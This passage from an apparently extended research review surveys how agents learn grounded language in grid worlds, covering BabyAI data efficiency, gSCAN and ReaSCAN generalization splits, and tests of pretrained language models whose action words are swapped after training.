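Most later researchers have kept BossLevel as the hardest test and tried to train agents on it with less data. *Temporal Latent Bottleneck* (Didolkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) added a slowly changing memory to a transformer. The resulting model learned BossLevel faster than an ordinary transformer but ended at a similar success rate.

Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, obtained a larger gain by also training the learner on the bot's subgoals, which demonstrations normally leave out. They modified the bot to describe its subgoals in words, such as "open the door", and trained a transformer to predict these descriptions as well as the bot's actions. With 50,000 demonstrations, this raised success on BossLevel from 40.2% to 70.3%. The agent needed the descriptions only in training. Predicting the bot's future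 actions instead of its subgoals gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the content of the descriptions and not just from predicting further ahead. The gain was much smaller on simpler levels such as GoTo, where success rose from 88.6% to 91.0%.

Mezghani and colleagues had a similar idea, but their agent also writes down its next subgoal while it acts. With a million demonstrations, writing subgoals raised the average on BossLevel from 73.6% to 85.2%, and results varied much less across the three runs. On Synth, which has no sequences of commands, it made the agent slightly worse.

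| Agent | Demonstrations | Success rate on BossLevel |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 77.0% |
| Hui and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 90.4% |
| Mezghani and colleagues, actions only | 1,000,000 | 73.6% |
| Mezghani and colleagues, with subgoals | 1,000,000 | 85.2% |
| Hejna and colleagues, actions only | 100,000 | 48.4% |
| Hejna and colleagues, with subgoals | 100,000 | 78.6% |

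With subgoal descriptions, 100,000 demonstrations give about the same result as a million did in 2018, though a human teacher would have to provide the descriptions for each demonstration. Hejna and colleagues found that this can be a good use of the teacher's time. When they started from 25,000 demonstrations, describing half of them helped more than collecting another 25,000 without descriptions.

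None of these agents exceeded BabyAI 1.1's score of 90.4%. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that Gato, a general-purpose network trained on hundreds of different control tasks, also fell short, scoring 75% on BossLevel. *DAIL* (October 2025) still used the BabyAI 1.1 design for its imitation agent.

Progress with very small datasets has relied partly on training with other data. *LISA* (Garg, Vaidyanath and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 2018 network reaches 33.3% after 1,000 demonstrations on GoToSeq, where the agent must go to several objects in order. Their own agent, which divides a task into reusable skills, reaches 59.4%. In *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) raised this to 63.9% by letting the part of the network that chooses skills run more slowly than the part that chooses actions. But their agent also starts with word representations from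 a network already trained on other text. Much recent work starts with a complete pretrained language model, which can learn BabyAI tasks from far fewer episodes.

### Words, memory or exploration

These experiments measure how much training an agent needs to learn language and control together. An agent can fail a BossLevel mission because it misunderstands "after", forgets which rooms it has searched, or never finds the right key, and the experiments count all three as the same failure.

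Comparing levels helps a little to separate the possible causes of failure. In GoToObjMaze, the agent must search nine rooms but does not need to read the instruction, and the 2018 agent solved 99.9% of missions after a million demonstrations. GoToSeq has the same number of rooms and demonstrations of about the same length, but the agent solved 95.4%. Long searches alone therefore do not explain the failures on GoToSeq. The agent may also fail to understand the sequence, to remember which parts it has done, or to tell the goal from the distractors, which GoToObjMaze lacks.

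Experiments that change one part of the task at a time would be more informative. Hejna and colleagues found that subgoal descriptions also helped in a version of BabyAI where the agent sees the whole grid, so the descriptions do more than make up for what the agent can't see. A similar experiment could give the agent the bot's ready-made tree of the instruction instead of the English sentence. If the agent still failed, trouble understanding the English could not be the cause.

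New public datasets make such comparisons easier. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of recorded training data that includes 170 BabyAI datasets, each with 1,000 episodes by the bot. Every level comes in two versions, one with the usual partial view and one with the full grid. Researchers can train the same network on both and measure how much less often it fails with the full grid. The bot's searching may complicate this comparison, because when the full grid already shows where a key is, nothing in the network's input explains why the bot is looking for it.

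Each dataset also stores the random seeds and software versions used to create it, so other groups can recreate the same missions or generate more. A thousand episodes is a thousandth of what the 2018 baseline used, so the collection is well suited to testing whether the hoped-for thousandfold improvement has been achieved. Younis and colleagues report no scores for BabyAI.

Training and test missions also come from the same generator, which full-grid datasets would not change. The test missions have new layouts but use the same vocabulary and kinds of task. An agent that learns GoToLocal from 148,000 demonstrations sees each of the eighteen commands about 8,000 times. On BossLevel, almost every test sentence is new, but its parts, such as "the grey key", are familiar from training. A score of 99% therefore shows that an agent can handle new arrangements of objects, but not whether it could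 follow "go to the grey key" if it had learned "grey" and "key" only from other phrases.

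## Tests on unseen combinations of words

An agent trained on GoToLocal could have learned its eighteen commands as six colour words, three object words and a rule for combining them, or as eighteen separate responses, one for each whole command. An experimenter can't distinguish the two by testing on new missions from the same generator, and so has to keep a combination such as "grey key" out of training. After training on the other seventeen commands, only an agent that had learned the words separately could go to the grey key.

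In this design, called a held-out split, the training data include each part of the chosen combination many times but never the combination itself, and the test data consist only of that combination. The split tests systematic generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar words by applying the rules that govern the old ones.

### From SCAN to gSCAN

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, is the best-known early test of this kind, though it has no world for an agent to act in. A network translates short commands into action symbols, so that "run twice" becomes RUN RUN. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the data as templates filled with four action words and two direction words. In one split, "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the test commands combine it with other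 words, as in "jump twice". Standard networks mostly failed this test. Because a SCAN command always has the same translation, a network can succeed without connecting any word to an object.

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, introduced grounded SCAN, or gSCAN, which adds a grid world to SCAN. The grid usually has six by six cells and contains circles, squares and cylinders in four colours and four sizes. A command tells the agent to walk to, push or pull an object, and may add an adverb, as in "push the small red square cautiously". The adverbs have fixed and rather odd meanings. Before every step, the agent must turn left, right, right and left if told to act "cautiously", or left four times if told to act "while spinning".

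The network receives the whole grid in encoded form, together with the command, and outputs the full sequence of actions in advance. It learns from more than 300,000 demonstrations. The score is the percentage of sequences that match exactly, so a single wrong action counts as a failure. This rules out trying one object after another, which works well on BabyAI's "go to" levels. The agent also doesn't have to search for anything or remember rooms it has visited, which makes failures easier to attribute to language than they are on BossLevel.

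gSCAN's generator also makes the commands clearer than BabyAI's. Exactly one object always fits the description. If the command includes a size word, the grid always contains a similar object of a different size, so that "small" has something to contrast with. Ruis and colleagues added this rule to match how people talk, since a speaker rarely says "the small square" when there is only one square. It means that the agent never has to ask or guess which object a speaker has in mind.

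### "The small circle", worked through

In one split, no training command refers to a circle of size 2 as "small". Circles of that size are the target in 29,966 training examples, but the commands use phrases like "the green circle" or "the big circle". At test time, the size-2 circle is the smaller one and the command calls it "small".

Suppose the agent starts at column 2, row 2, facing east, and the command is "walk to the small red circle". A red circle of size 2 is at column 5, row 4, and another of size 4 is at column 3, row 6. The correct output is "walk" three times, "turn right", and "walk" twice. An agent that picked the larger circle would output "walk", "turn right", and "walk" four times.

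At least two rules fit the training data. Under the intended rule, "small" refers to the smaller of the objects that match the rest of the description. Under the second rule, "small circle" means a circle of size 1 or 3. The second rule works throughout training because whenever a size-2 circle appeared beside a small circle, the size-2 circle was the larger one and so the wrong answer. It fails on every test mission. The training data favour the intended rule in one respect, since they contain small squares and small cylinders of size 2.

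The baseline network of Ruis and colleagues scored 35.02% on this split, and 53.00% when the command also named the colour. In that case the generator always supplies two sizes of the named object, so a network that identified the red circles and chose between them at random would score about 50%. The network had apparently learned to use the colour and the shape, but not the word "small", to pick out the object.

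### The other splits

A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, tested a general-purpose Transformer on all the splits except the one for longer sequences. The table gives the mean percentage of exact matches and the standard deviation across training runs (three for the baseline and five for the Transformer).

| Split | What is new at test time | Ruis and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
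|---|---|---|---|
| Random | only the arrangement of the grid | 97.69 ± 0.22 | 99.95 ± 0.02 |
| Yellow squares | commands that call a yellow square "yellow" | 54.96 ± 39.39 | 99.90 ± 0.06 |
| Red squares | a red square as the target | 23.51 ± 21.82 | 99.25 ± 0.91 |
| New direction | a target to the south-west | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Relative size | a size-2 circle called "small" | 35.02 ± 2.35 | 99.02 ± 1.16 |
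| Class inference | pushing a square of size 3 | 92.52 ± 6.75 | 99.98 ± 0.01 |
| Adverb from one example | "cautiously", demonstrated once | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adverb with a new verb | "pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.70 ± 4.59 | 22.16 ± 0.01 |
| Longer sequences | more than 15 actions | 2.10 ± 0.05 | not tested |

The two splits with squares test different things. In the yellow-square split, only the phrase "yellow square" is new, because yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples but always under names such as "the square" or "the big square". Red squares appear in training as background objects but never as the target. When the command in the red-square split included "the red square", the baseline succeeded 8.48% of the time, compared with 16.67% for choosing an object at random. It seems to have learned from training that red squares are never the target.

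The baseline's results for yellow squares had a standard deviation of 39 points over three runs, so the best and worst runs must have differed by at least 68 points. All three runs used the same design and training data, and their scores on the random split varied by a fraction of a point. The demonstrations were therefore consistent with more than one rule, and chance determined which one the network learned. A single run on such a split would provide almost no evidence about the type of network.

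Class inference is the only systematic split on which the baseline did well. Objects of sizes 3 and 4 are "heavy", and the agent must push or pull them twice to move them by one cell. Training includes pulling squares of size 3 and pushing circles and cylinders of that size, but pushing those squares appears only in the test. The network only had to repeat the push, as it had learned to do with very similar objects.

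The test of "cautiously" differs somewhat because it measures how quickly a network can learn a new word. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to fifty raised the baseline's accuracy to only 4.63%. In the split for longer sequences, the grid is twelve by twelve cells and the network trains on sequences of up to 15 actions. It succeeded on 19.32% of test sequences with 16 actions, 1.71% of those with 17, and fewer than 1% of longer ones.

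### Finding the object and producing the actions

The Transformer of Qiu and colleagues has one stream for the words and another for the grid, and cross-modal attention lets each stream draw on the other at several stages. Earlier networks for gSCAN passed information only from the words to the grid. Removing cross-modal attention lowered the score from 99.02% to 43.19% on relative size and from 99.90% to 31.42% on yellow squares.

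On the two adverb splits, the Transformer ended at the right place in 98% and 88% of missions but rarely or never produced the right action sequence, because it got the manner of moving wrong. With targets to the south-west, it reached the correct row or the correct column in about 78% of missions, but never both. To reach such a target, an agent that starts facing east and travels horizontally first has to turn left twice, walk, turn left again and walk. No training demonstration contains three left turns in this arrangement.

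Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, confirmed this by telling their Transformer, GroCoT, which cell the target was in. It still scored 0% on the new direction, 0% on "cautiously" and 23.4% on pulling while spinning. These three failures therefore involve new combinations of actions in the output and have little to do with matching words to objects (grounding).

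Sikarwar and colleagues also examined why Transformers match new combinations of colour and shape so easily. They reduced the task to identifying the cell that a command refers to. A network with a single attention layer scored 100% on every held-out combination of colour and shape, in one case after a change to the training data. Each word of "red cylinder" adds to the score of every cell with the matching property, so a red cylinder gets two additions and a red circle or a blue cylinder gets one. The network chooses the cell with the highest total. FiLM layers can pick out BabyAI's red ball in much the same way. The method works for unseen pairs because the input already codes colour and shape separately. A near-perfect score on red squares is therefore good evidence that the network combines the two words, but the grid's designers made the task easier by separating the properties in advance.

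The most successful general method for "pull while spinning" gives the network worked examples at test time. In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) trained one model to generate related commands for the same grid, such as pushing the object while spinning or pulling it hesitantly. A second model solves these commands, and a third uses the solutions to work out how to carry out the original one. This raised the success rate from 22% to 80%. When they used a language model to rewrite the commands in more varied English, the method still succeeded 59% of the time.

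Yet the third model reached only 3% on the new direction and 0% on "cautiously". Spilsbury and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In training, they constantly swapped the meanings of the action symbols so that the model had to rely on the examples. Under such a swap, "four left turns, then pull" has the same pattern as "four left turns, then push", which is common in the training data. Only 6% of the training data match the pattern for walking south-west under any swap, and 0.0001% match the one for "cautiously". The model seems to have learned to put new symbols into familiar patterns rather than how "while spinning" changes any verb.

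### Relations between objects, and tests that are too easy or unfair

The Transformer had nearly solved the splits that depend on finding the target, so Qiu and colleagues made the descriptions harder. In their new tasks, the command mentions a second object, as in "a blue square north of a red circle", and the grid contains other blue squares as distractors. The Transformer scored 94.66% on a random split, but 49.58% when the target was a yellow square and 49.50% when it was south-west of the second object, two kinds of target absent from training. Removing cross-modal attention raised the south-west score to 87.10% but lowered the yellow-square score to 10.76%, so neither version generalised well overall.

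GroCoT later scored at least 96.5% on all of these splits. Its main changes were to encode each cell's row and column directly and to let each stream process its own input before exchanging information with the other. As with BabyAI 1.1, trouble reading the grid had caused part of the apparent difficulty with language.

In *ReaSCAN*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) made the more basic criticism that an agent can often solve gSCAN without combining the words. Word order never matters, because each command has one verb, one object and at most one adverb. The generator makes sure that size words are needed, but not that colour and shape words are. In the yellow-square split, an agent needs both "yellow" and "square" in only 62.7% of test examples. In another 25.2%, the colour alone identifies the target, usually because nothing else in the grid is yellow. Short descriptions also come with fewer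 distractors, so "the circle" has only one wrong alternative.

ReaSCAN's commands contain relative clauses, such as "the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square". Its generator adds distractor objects chosen to catch particular mistakes. One might fit the command if the agent ignored the relative clause, and another if it swapped the descriptions of the two objects. On commands with two relative clauses and no held-out combinations, a network much like the gSCAN baseline scored 52.77% with these distractors and 89.81% with randomly chosen ones. How well an agent seems to understand the same sentences can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the grid.

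When the targets were red squares, which had not been targets in training, the best gSCAN network that Wu and colleagues tested scored 42.05% on ReaSCAN, compared with about 80% on gSCAN. GroCoT has since reached 93.1% on the same ReaSCAN test. The difficulty is in finding the target, since GroCoT scored 99.9% on every ReaSCAN split when Sikarwar and colleagues gave it the target's cell.

One ReaSCAN split remained hard for GroCoT, which scored 27.3%. Its commands chain two relative clauses. For example, the agent might have to find a yellow circle that is in the same column as a red cylinder that is in the same row as a blue square. The second clause describes the cylinder, but in training, second clauses always begin with "and" and describe the first object. Sikarwar and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the training data distinguishes "and" from a second "that is". It is therefore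 reasonable for a network to treat the two as synonyms, and GroCoT's answers matched that reading 93% of the time. Once its training data included commands with two chained clauses, GroCoT scored 85.6% on commands with three.

Researchers disagree about how much evidence training must provide for a split to be fair. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) says that training should show how every operation acts on every value it can take. Applied literally, this standard would arguably exclude gSCAN's "pull while spinning" split, because "while spinning" never acts on "pull" in training. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) rejects the standard for research on human-like generalization. People understand a phrase in the subject of a sentence even if they have met it only in the object, so it is fair to expect the same of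 a network. This lenient view suits gSCAN better, because "while spinning" acts in the same way on every verb in training, which clearly makes the intended rule the simplest. ReaSCAN's training data, by contrast, gave the network no reason to prefer the intended reading of "that is".

### How the world affects generalization

Poor results in a grid may also be partly due to the grid itself. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, then tested whether the agents could put the other seven on the bed. Agents in a simulated 3D room succeeded in 63% of test episodes. Agents in a grid world with the same commands succeeded in 40%, although both groups had learned the training tasks almost perfectly.

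Most of the gap closed when the team showed the grid agent only the five-by-five area around itself instead of the whole nine-by-nine grid from above. Its success on the new commands rose to 60%. Training became harder, but the agent now appeared in the same place in every view, so what it learned in one part of the grid applied directly in another. BabyAI's view also moves with the agent, while gSCAN shows the whole grid from a fixed position. This may make generalization harder in gSCAN than in BabyAI, though nobody in these studies ran the same split in both.

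The variety of the training commands mattered as well. Hill and colleagues taught agents commands like "find a box" for many objects and "find something that is not a box" for only some of them. With six negated words in training, agents applied "not" correctly to other words in 40% of trials, which is below chance in a room with two objects. This rose to 60% with 40 words and 78% with 100. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) found a similar effect with a version of SCAN's grammar. Generalization improved as the training examples were spread more evenly over the possible words, and an even spread could partly make up for having fewer of them.

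These results make it hard to say in general whether a type of network can generalise systematically, because the same network may misapply "not" to new words after six examples but apply it correctly after a hundred. The results also suggest that BabyAI is limited as a training ground, since its few colours and object types give an agent little variety from which to learn a general rule.

### Whether a high score shows that an agent learned the rule

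The main objection to held-out splits is that researchers know in advance which combination is missing and can design a method to supply it. One method for SCAN builds the interchangeability of verbs into the network, so whatever the network learns about "walk" also applies to "jump". Another, GECA, adds training examples by swapping phrases that occur in similar contexts. GECA did well on SCAN. When Ruis and colleagues tried it on gSCAN, it raised the score on red squares from 23.51% to 78.77%, which is the kind of gap it is designed to fill. It did not help with yellow squares or relative size, and it lowered the score on the random split by ten points.

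*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey, takes up an argument from 2018 that simple modelling tricks are enough for good SCAN scores. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports a score of 99.59% on SCAN for a system that trained only on random grammars. However, the system needs a specification of the grammar, so the result reflects its ability to apply rules more than its ability to discover them. Researchers still use SCAN, for example in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026).

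The splits are useful because each isolates one rule, so researchers can tell what went wrong. A drop in performance on BossLevel could have many causes, whereas gSCAN's splits showed specifically that Transformers find new objects but fail to produce new sequences of actions. Most of gSCAN's splits also share one training set, which makes it harder to tailor a model to one split, as GECA's mixed results show. Qiu and colleagues' Transformer beat several specialised designs without any component made for a particular split.

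This defence works better for failures than for successes. If a split is fair, a network that fails it has not learned the rule in a usable form, but one that passes may have learned only something narrower that happens to cover the held-out cases. The way researchers choose which version of a network to test can also raise the final score when results vary as much as they do here. Sikarwar and colleagues, for example, chose the best version of GroCoT using a validation set that contained a few examples from each held-out split, although the network did not train on them.

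*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a network can pass these tests with a narrower ability than general composition. The paper re-examines a method that Lake and Baroni presented in 2023 as a solution to the problem of understanding new combinations. The network trains on many small invented languages. For each new language, it receives fourteen examples and must work out what other phrases mean. It answered 95.2% of new queries correctly, but 178 of the 200 test languages used a combination of rule types that had also occurred in training, so most of the test consisted of new words in familiar structures.

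Willkomm and colleagues then tested two rules together, one that reverses the order of its two parts and one that keeps it. Given examples of both, the network had to interpret phrases that applied three rules in a row, alternating between the two. When asked about the inner and outer steps separately, the network got both right in at least 98.8% of cases. For the whole phrase, it got 0% or 2.6% right, depending on which rule came first and last. Both rules, and phrases of this length, were within the range of its training, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed the problem.

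Qi, Ye and Bian (2026) think in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* that existing benchmarks also leave out planning. SCAN's commands state the actions, and in gSCAN and ReaSCAN the route is obvious once the agent has found the target. Their test has no words. A network sees two six-by-six boards of digits and must find moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that turn one board into the other. The largest network they trained solved 79.6% of ordinary test problems, but 55.3% of a set in which moves often partly cancel each other out. When they rearranged those problems so that the moves affected separate areas, it solved 78.4%. BabyAI has a little of this interaction between moves, for example when an agent moves a ball out of a doorway and must not drop it in front of the next doorway.

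None of these networks had learned from general text beforehand. Spilsbury and colleagues chose this deliberately, to be sure that their model had not already seen the test combinations. This is almost impossible to ensure with a large language model, since ordinary text often mentions things like red squares and small circles. One way round the problem is to use invented words. In 2022, Sikarwar and colleagues described a three-by-three grid to two early OpenAI models, GPT-3 and Codex, and asked for the position of an object such as the red circle. GPT-3 answered 65% of the questions correctly and Codex 95%. When the description used nonsense words for the colours and shapes, and the models had to work out their meanings from thirty examples, the scores fell to 30% and 25%. There were only twenty questions, and both models are long obsolete.

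Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. *Grid-Bench* (2026) gave six large language models a grid, explicit rules and a list of changes, and asked for the final state. Accuracy fell sharply as the lists grew, and models that did about equally well on single changes differed widely on long lists. The benchmark measures how well a model tracks changes to the grid when given the rules. It held out no combinations, so it doesn't show whether the models would generalise to new ones.

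## Changing the words after training

A pretrained language model has already learned far more English than BabyAI uses, so experimenters can run a test that would make little sense with the earlier networks. They train the model in the grid with one set of words, swap some of them for others, and measure how much of its skill remains. The agent should cope with "move ahead" in place of "go forward" if it relies on the ordinary meanings of words, but it may not if it has only learned to produce certain phrases.

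Carta and colleagues ran a series of these tests in 2023. Their model was tiny by today's standards, and results from later experiments with larger models only partly match theirs.

### A grid described in sentences

The team first wrote BabyAI-Text, a text wrapper that lets a language model act in the grid. It keeps BabyAI's grid, missions and rewards but replaces the numbers for each cell with a list of sentences. In the GoToRedBall mission from the first section, the agent started in the north-west corner facing east, with the red ball out of view. Its first list would include "You see a red box 5 steps forward" and "You see a green ball 3 steps right and 2 steps forward", which describe two of the distractors.

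This removes the little vision that BabyAI requires and also counts the cells for the agent. The agent still has only a partial view and must find its own way around objects. It also needs some memory, which the prompt supplies as the last three observations and the two actions between them. The agent loses anything it saw earlier, but this matters less here than in BabyAI's mazes because every mission takes place in one room.

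The wrapper also makes the target easier to find. Once the red ball comes into view, the words "red ball" appear in both the command and the description, so an agent can locate the ball by matching the words, without having to connect "ball" to anything else.

### GLAM: choosing actions by the probability of their words

A language model gives a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Carta and colleagues' method, GLAM (short for "grounded language models"), uses these probabilities to choose actions. If an action phrase a consists of the words w₁, w₂ and so on, its probability after the prompt p is

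P(a | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁) × …

GLAM calculates this for every available action and divides each result by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1. The agent then picks an action at random using these probabilities. It can't produce a phrase that isn't an action, because GLAM considers only the available actions.

Suppose that only three actions are available and the target is straight ahead. With invented numbers, training might change the model like this:

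| Action | Before training | Share | After training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn left | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 50% | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 5% |
| turn right | 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.012 | 30% | 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 | 5% |
| go forward | 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 | 20% | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.270 | 90% |

The training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A small added network estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. When an action turns out better than expected, PPO adjusts the language model itself to make the words of that action more probable in similar situations. PPO also limits how much any one update can change the model.

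### How quickly the model learned

The team trained Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, for 1.5 million steps on a mix of five types of task: going to an object, picking one up, putting one next to another, picking one up and going to another, and unlocking a door. Each room contained eight distractors. The model reached a success rate of 0.8 after 250,000 steps and 0.9 after about 600,000. A reinforcement learning agent of the 2018 type, which received BabyAI's usual numbers instead of text, had almost reached 0.4 after 1.5 million steps.

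The comparison probably overstates the language model's advantage somewhat, because Hui and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that changes to the 2018 network could cut the practice it needed on GoToLocal by more than two thirds. Even so, the language model learned remarkably fast. Each step is a single action, so 250,000 steps amount to tens of thousands of missions at most, which is still too many for a human teacher. In *BabyDS*, Ashrafzadeh, Hough and Eshghi (2026) give this as a reason to learn a grammar from demonstrations instead of using a pretrained model.

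The agent's success rate also varied widely between tasks. After training, it succeeded in 89% of test missions overall, but in only 22% of those that said "pick up A, then go to B" and 17% of those that used "after". If all five types of task had counted equally, a rate of about 20% on one type would have limited the average to 84%, even with perfect scores on the rest. The overall rate was higher because easy missions finish sooner, so more of the finished missions were easy ones. The agent also never found a reliable way to unlock doors.

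To see how much pretraining helped, the team trained a copy of Flan-T5 that kept its pretrained word representations but started with random values everywhere else. Its score stayed below 0.2. However, this copy also chose its actions through a new output layer, because GLAM's way of scoring words failed without pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

A further experiment on the go-to task helps separate them. The team also gave the fully pretrained model the new output layer. It did no better than the models without pretraining for the first 250,000 steps, then improved suddenly. So pretraining helped little at first unless the model could choose actions by predicting words, which it had learned to do from text. Model size also mattered, since an 80-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 learned much less well under GLAM.

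### New names, new actions and a new language

The team then changed the words without further training. The results are averages over two training runs, each tested on 1,000 missions. The two French tests used only the go-to task, on which random actions succeed more often.

| Change | Example | Success before | Success after | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar nouns | "key" becomes "chair" | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
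| Unfamiliar colour words | "red" becomes "vermillion" | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Invented names | "red key" becomes "faze dax" | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for actions | "go forward" becomes "move ahead" | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| New pairing of tasks | "pick up A, then pick up B" | (new task) | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Actions in French | "go forward" becomes "aller tout droit" | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Everything in French | "key" also becomes "clef" | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

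The paper gives inconsistent results for invented names. The text reports that they reduced success by 13%, which would leave about 0.77, but the results table gives 0.88. In a separate test on the go-to task, success fell from 0.82 to 0.74. By any of these figures, the agent kept most of its skill.

Carta and colleagues conclude that the model had grounded the words that describe the layout of the room, such as "left" and "steps". This seems right, since the agent could still walk to a "faze dax" that was two steps to its left. But the result is almost no evidence about whether the model had grounded the nouns. The new name appeared in both the command and the description of the view, so the agent could still find its target by matching the words. It could also have done this in another test, where it scored 0.87 on objects, such as the red key, that had never been targets in training. That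 test resembles gSCAN's red-square split but is much easier.

Matching doesn't help with the action words, because the agent has to choose the phrase. When the team replaced the actions with synonyms, success fell by 87%. They suggest that the model had overfitted to its action vocabulary, and the way GLAM chooses actions shows how this could happen. In the example above, training raised the probability of "go" followed by "forward". It didn't reward "move" followed by "ahead", so the trained model might still give that phrase a probability of only 0.002, and "rotate left" and "rotate right" 0.004 each. The agent would then turn four times out of five, even though it had learned to go straight on when the commands used the old words.

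The team had also asked Flan-T5 whether each pair of phrases was synonymous, and used only the pairs it accepted. The model could therefore recognise the synonyms when asked, but this didn't carry over to its choice of actions.

Carta and colleagues nevertheless argue that training slightly improved the grounding of the synonyms, because the untrained model scored even lower. This is hard to accept because random actions do at least as well as the trained agent. The reported margin of 0.12 also implies that one run scored about 0.07 and the other about 0.17, so neither was clearly better than chance.

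In another experiment, the team trained Flan-T5 from the start in a world where "turn left" turned the agent right and "turn right" turned it left. The model did worse at first but soon learned about as fast as in the normal world. The ordinary meaning of "left" gave it a head start in the normal world, but rewards could quickly replace that meaning with whatever the phrase did in this grid. By the definition of functional grounding, the model had grounded "turn left" equally well in both worlds.

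In French, the agent did far worse than random, almost certainly because it repeated unhelpful actions. GLAM's scoring may have contributed, because it multiplies one probability per word and so tends to favour short phrases. "Prendre" (pick up) is one word, while "aller tout droit" (go forward) is three. Training can correct this bias only for the phrases it includes.

With only the actions in French, success rose to 0.15, which Carta and colleagues interpret as some transfer to related words. But the untrained model scored 0.26 on the same test, so training in English seems to have made the model worse at choosing actions in French.

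The new pairing of tasks is weak evidence about whether the agent can combine what it has learned, because picking up two objects in order would have to build on "pick up A, then go to B", which the agent hadn't mastered. The team also compared two prompts that described the same room, with a blue ball on the left and a red box on the right. The trained model correctly favored turning left when told to "pick up the blue ball then go to the red box", but it favored turning right when told to "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball". It seems to have followed the order in which the prompt mentioned the objects.

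Two training runs are also very few. The team calculated its 99% margins by multiplying the standard error by 2.58, which suits large samples. For two runs, the usual small-sample correction raises that multiplier to about 64. The fall from 0.89 to 0.12 is too big and consistent to be an accident of training, but differences of a few points are not meaningful. More runs would have been expensive, since each one with the 780-million-parameter model needed eight high-end graphics processors.

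### Trial and error against copying

Carta and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with imitation on the go-to task. They trained one copy of Flan-T5 by trial and error for 400,000 steps and two others on 400,000 recorded actions, one using actions from BabyAI's bot and the other using actions from the agent trained by trial and error.

| Training | Success | Success with invented names |
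|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Imitation of the bot | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Imitation of the trained agent | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Reinforcement learning may have done better because an agent that learns by trial and error practises recovering from its own mistakes. An agent that copies the bot sees only the situations the bot reached, and the bot rarely needs to recover. Carta and colleagues regard the result as support for learning through interaction.

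However, the margins for the copying agents are 0.07 or 0.08, and there are other possible explanations. The bot remembers every cell it has seen, while the language model receives only three observations, so some of the bot's actions must have depended on information the model lacked. The copying agents also went through their data only once, with a learning rate 500 times higher than the one for reinforcement learning, and different settings might have closed the gap. There is also no sign that reinforcement learning made the model less dependent on familiar names. Its success fell by eight points with invented names, compared with ten for the agent that copied the bot.

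### Later tests with larger models

A year later, some of the same researchers returned to BabyAI-Text in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024). They trained each model five times and changed how the prompt presented its information. The success rate of a model trained on prompts with one item per line fell by more than 30% when the same items appeared between tags, as in a web page's source code. Models of up to 7 billion parameters showed a similar trend. The researchers had corrected GLAM's bias towards short phrases, so that bias can't explain the drop.

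The team then compared the models' internal representations in a text game about household tasks. The representations of two different situations in the same format were almost identical, with a similarity of about 0.99, while those of the same situation in two formats had a similarity of only about 0.5. Adding a training objective that pulled together the representations of different descriptions of the same situation made the models more robust. In the household game, the smallest model's success rate with a new format was 0.92, compared with 0.77 after ordinary training on four formats. The results in BabyAI-Text were more mixed.

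The closest recent repetition of the test with action synonyms gives a much milder result. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to imitate recorded runs in BabyAI and other text environments. They then replaced the names of the actions with synonyms or with meaningless tokens. The BabyAI scores are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100:

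| Trained model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 86.1 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 82.3 | 79.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.9 | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 83.3 | 81.3 | 75.5 |

With only 90 test missions, most of these differences could be due to chance. Scores did not fall by anything close to the 87% seen in 2023, even with meaningless names. Model size is one possible reason, but the test was also easier because the prompt explained what each action did, while Carta and colleagues' prompt only listed the names. Three of the four models had also scored above 77 before any training, so their performance may have depended less on what they learned from the recordings.

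The same models were less robust in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, where changing the action names lowered their scores by 14 to 24 points on average. One agent kept writing "go to" even after receiving an instruction from the environment to use "navigate to" instead. Gu and colleagues suggest that models tend to memorise action names when they have to learn many actions from limited data.

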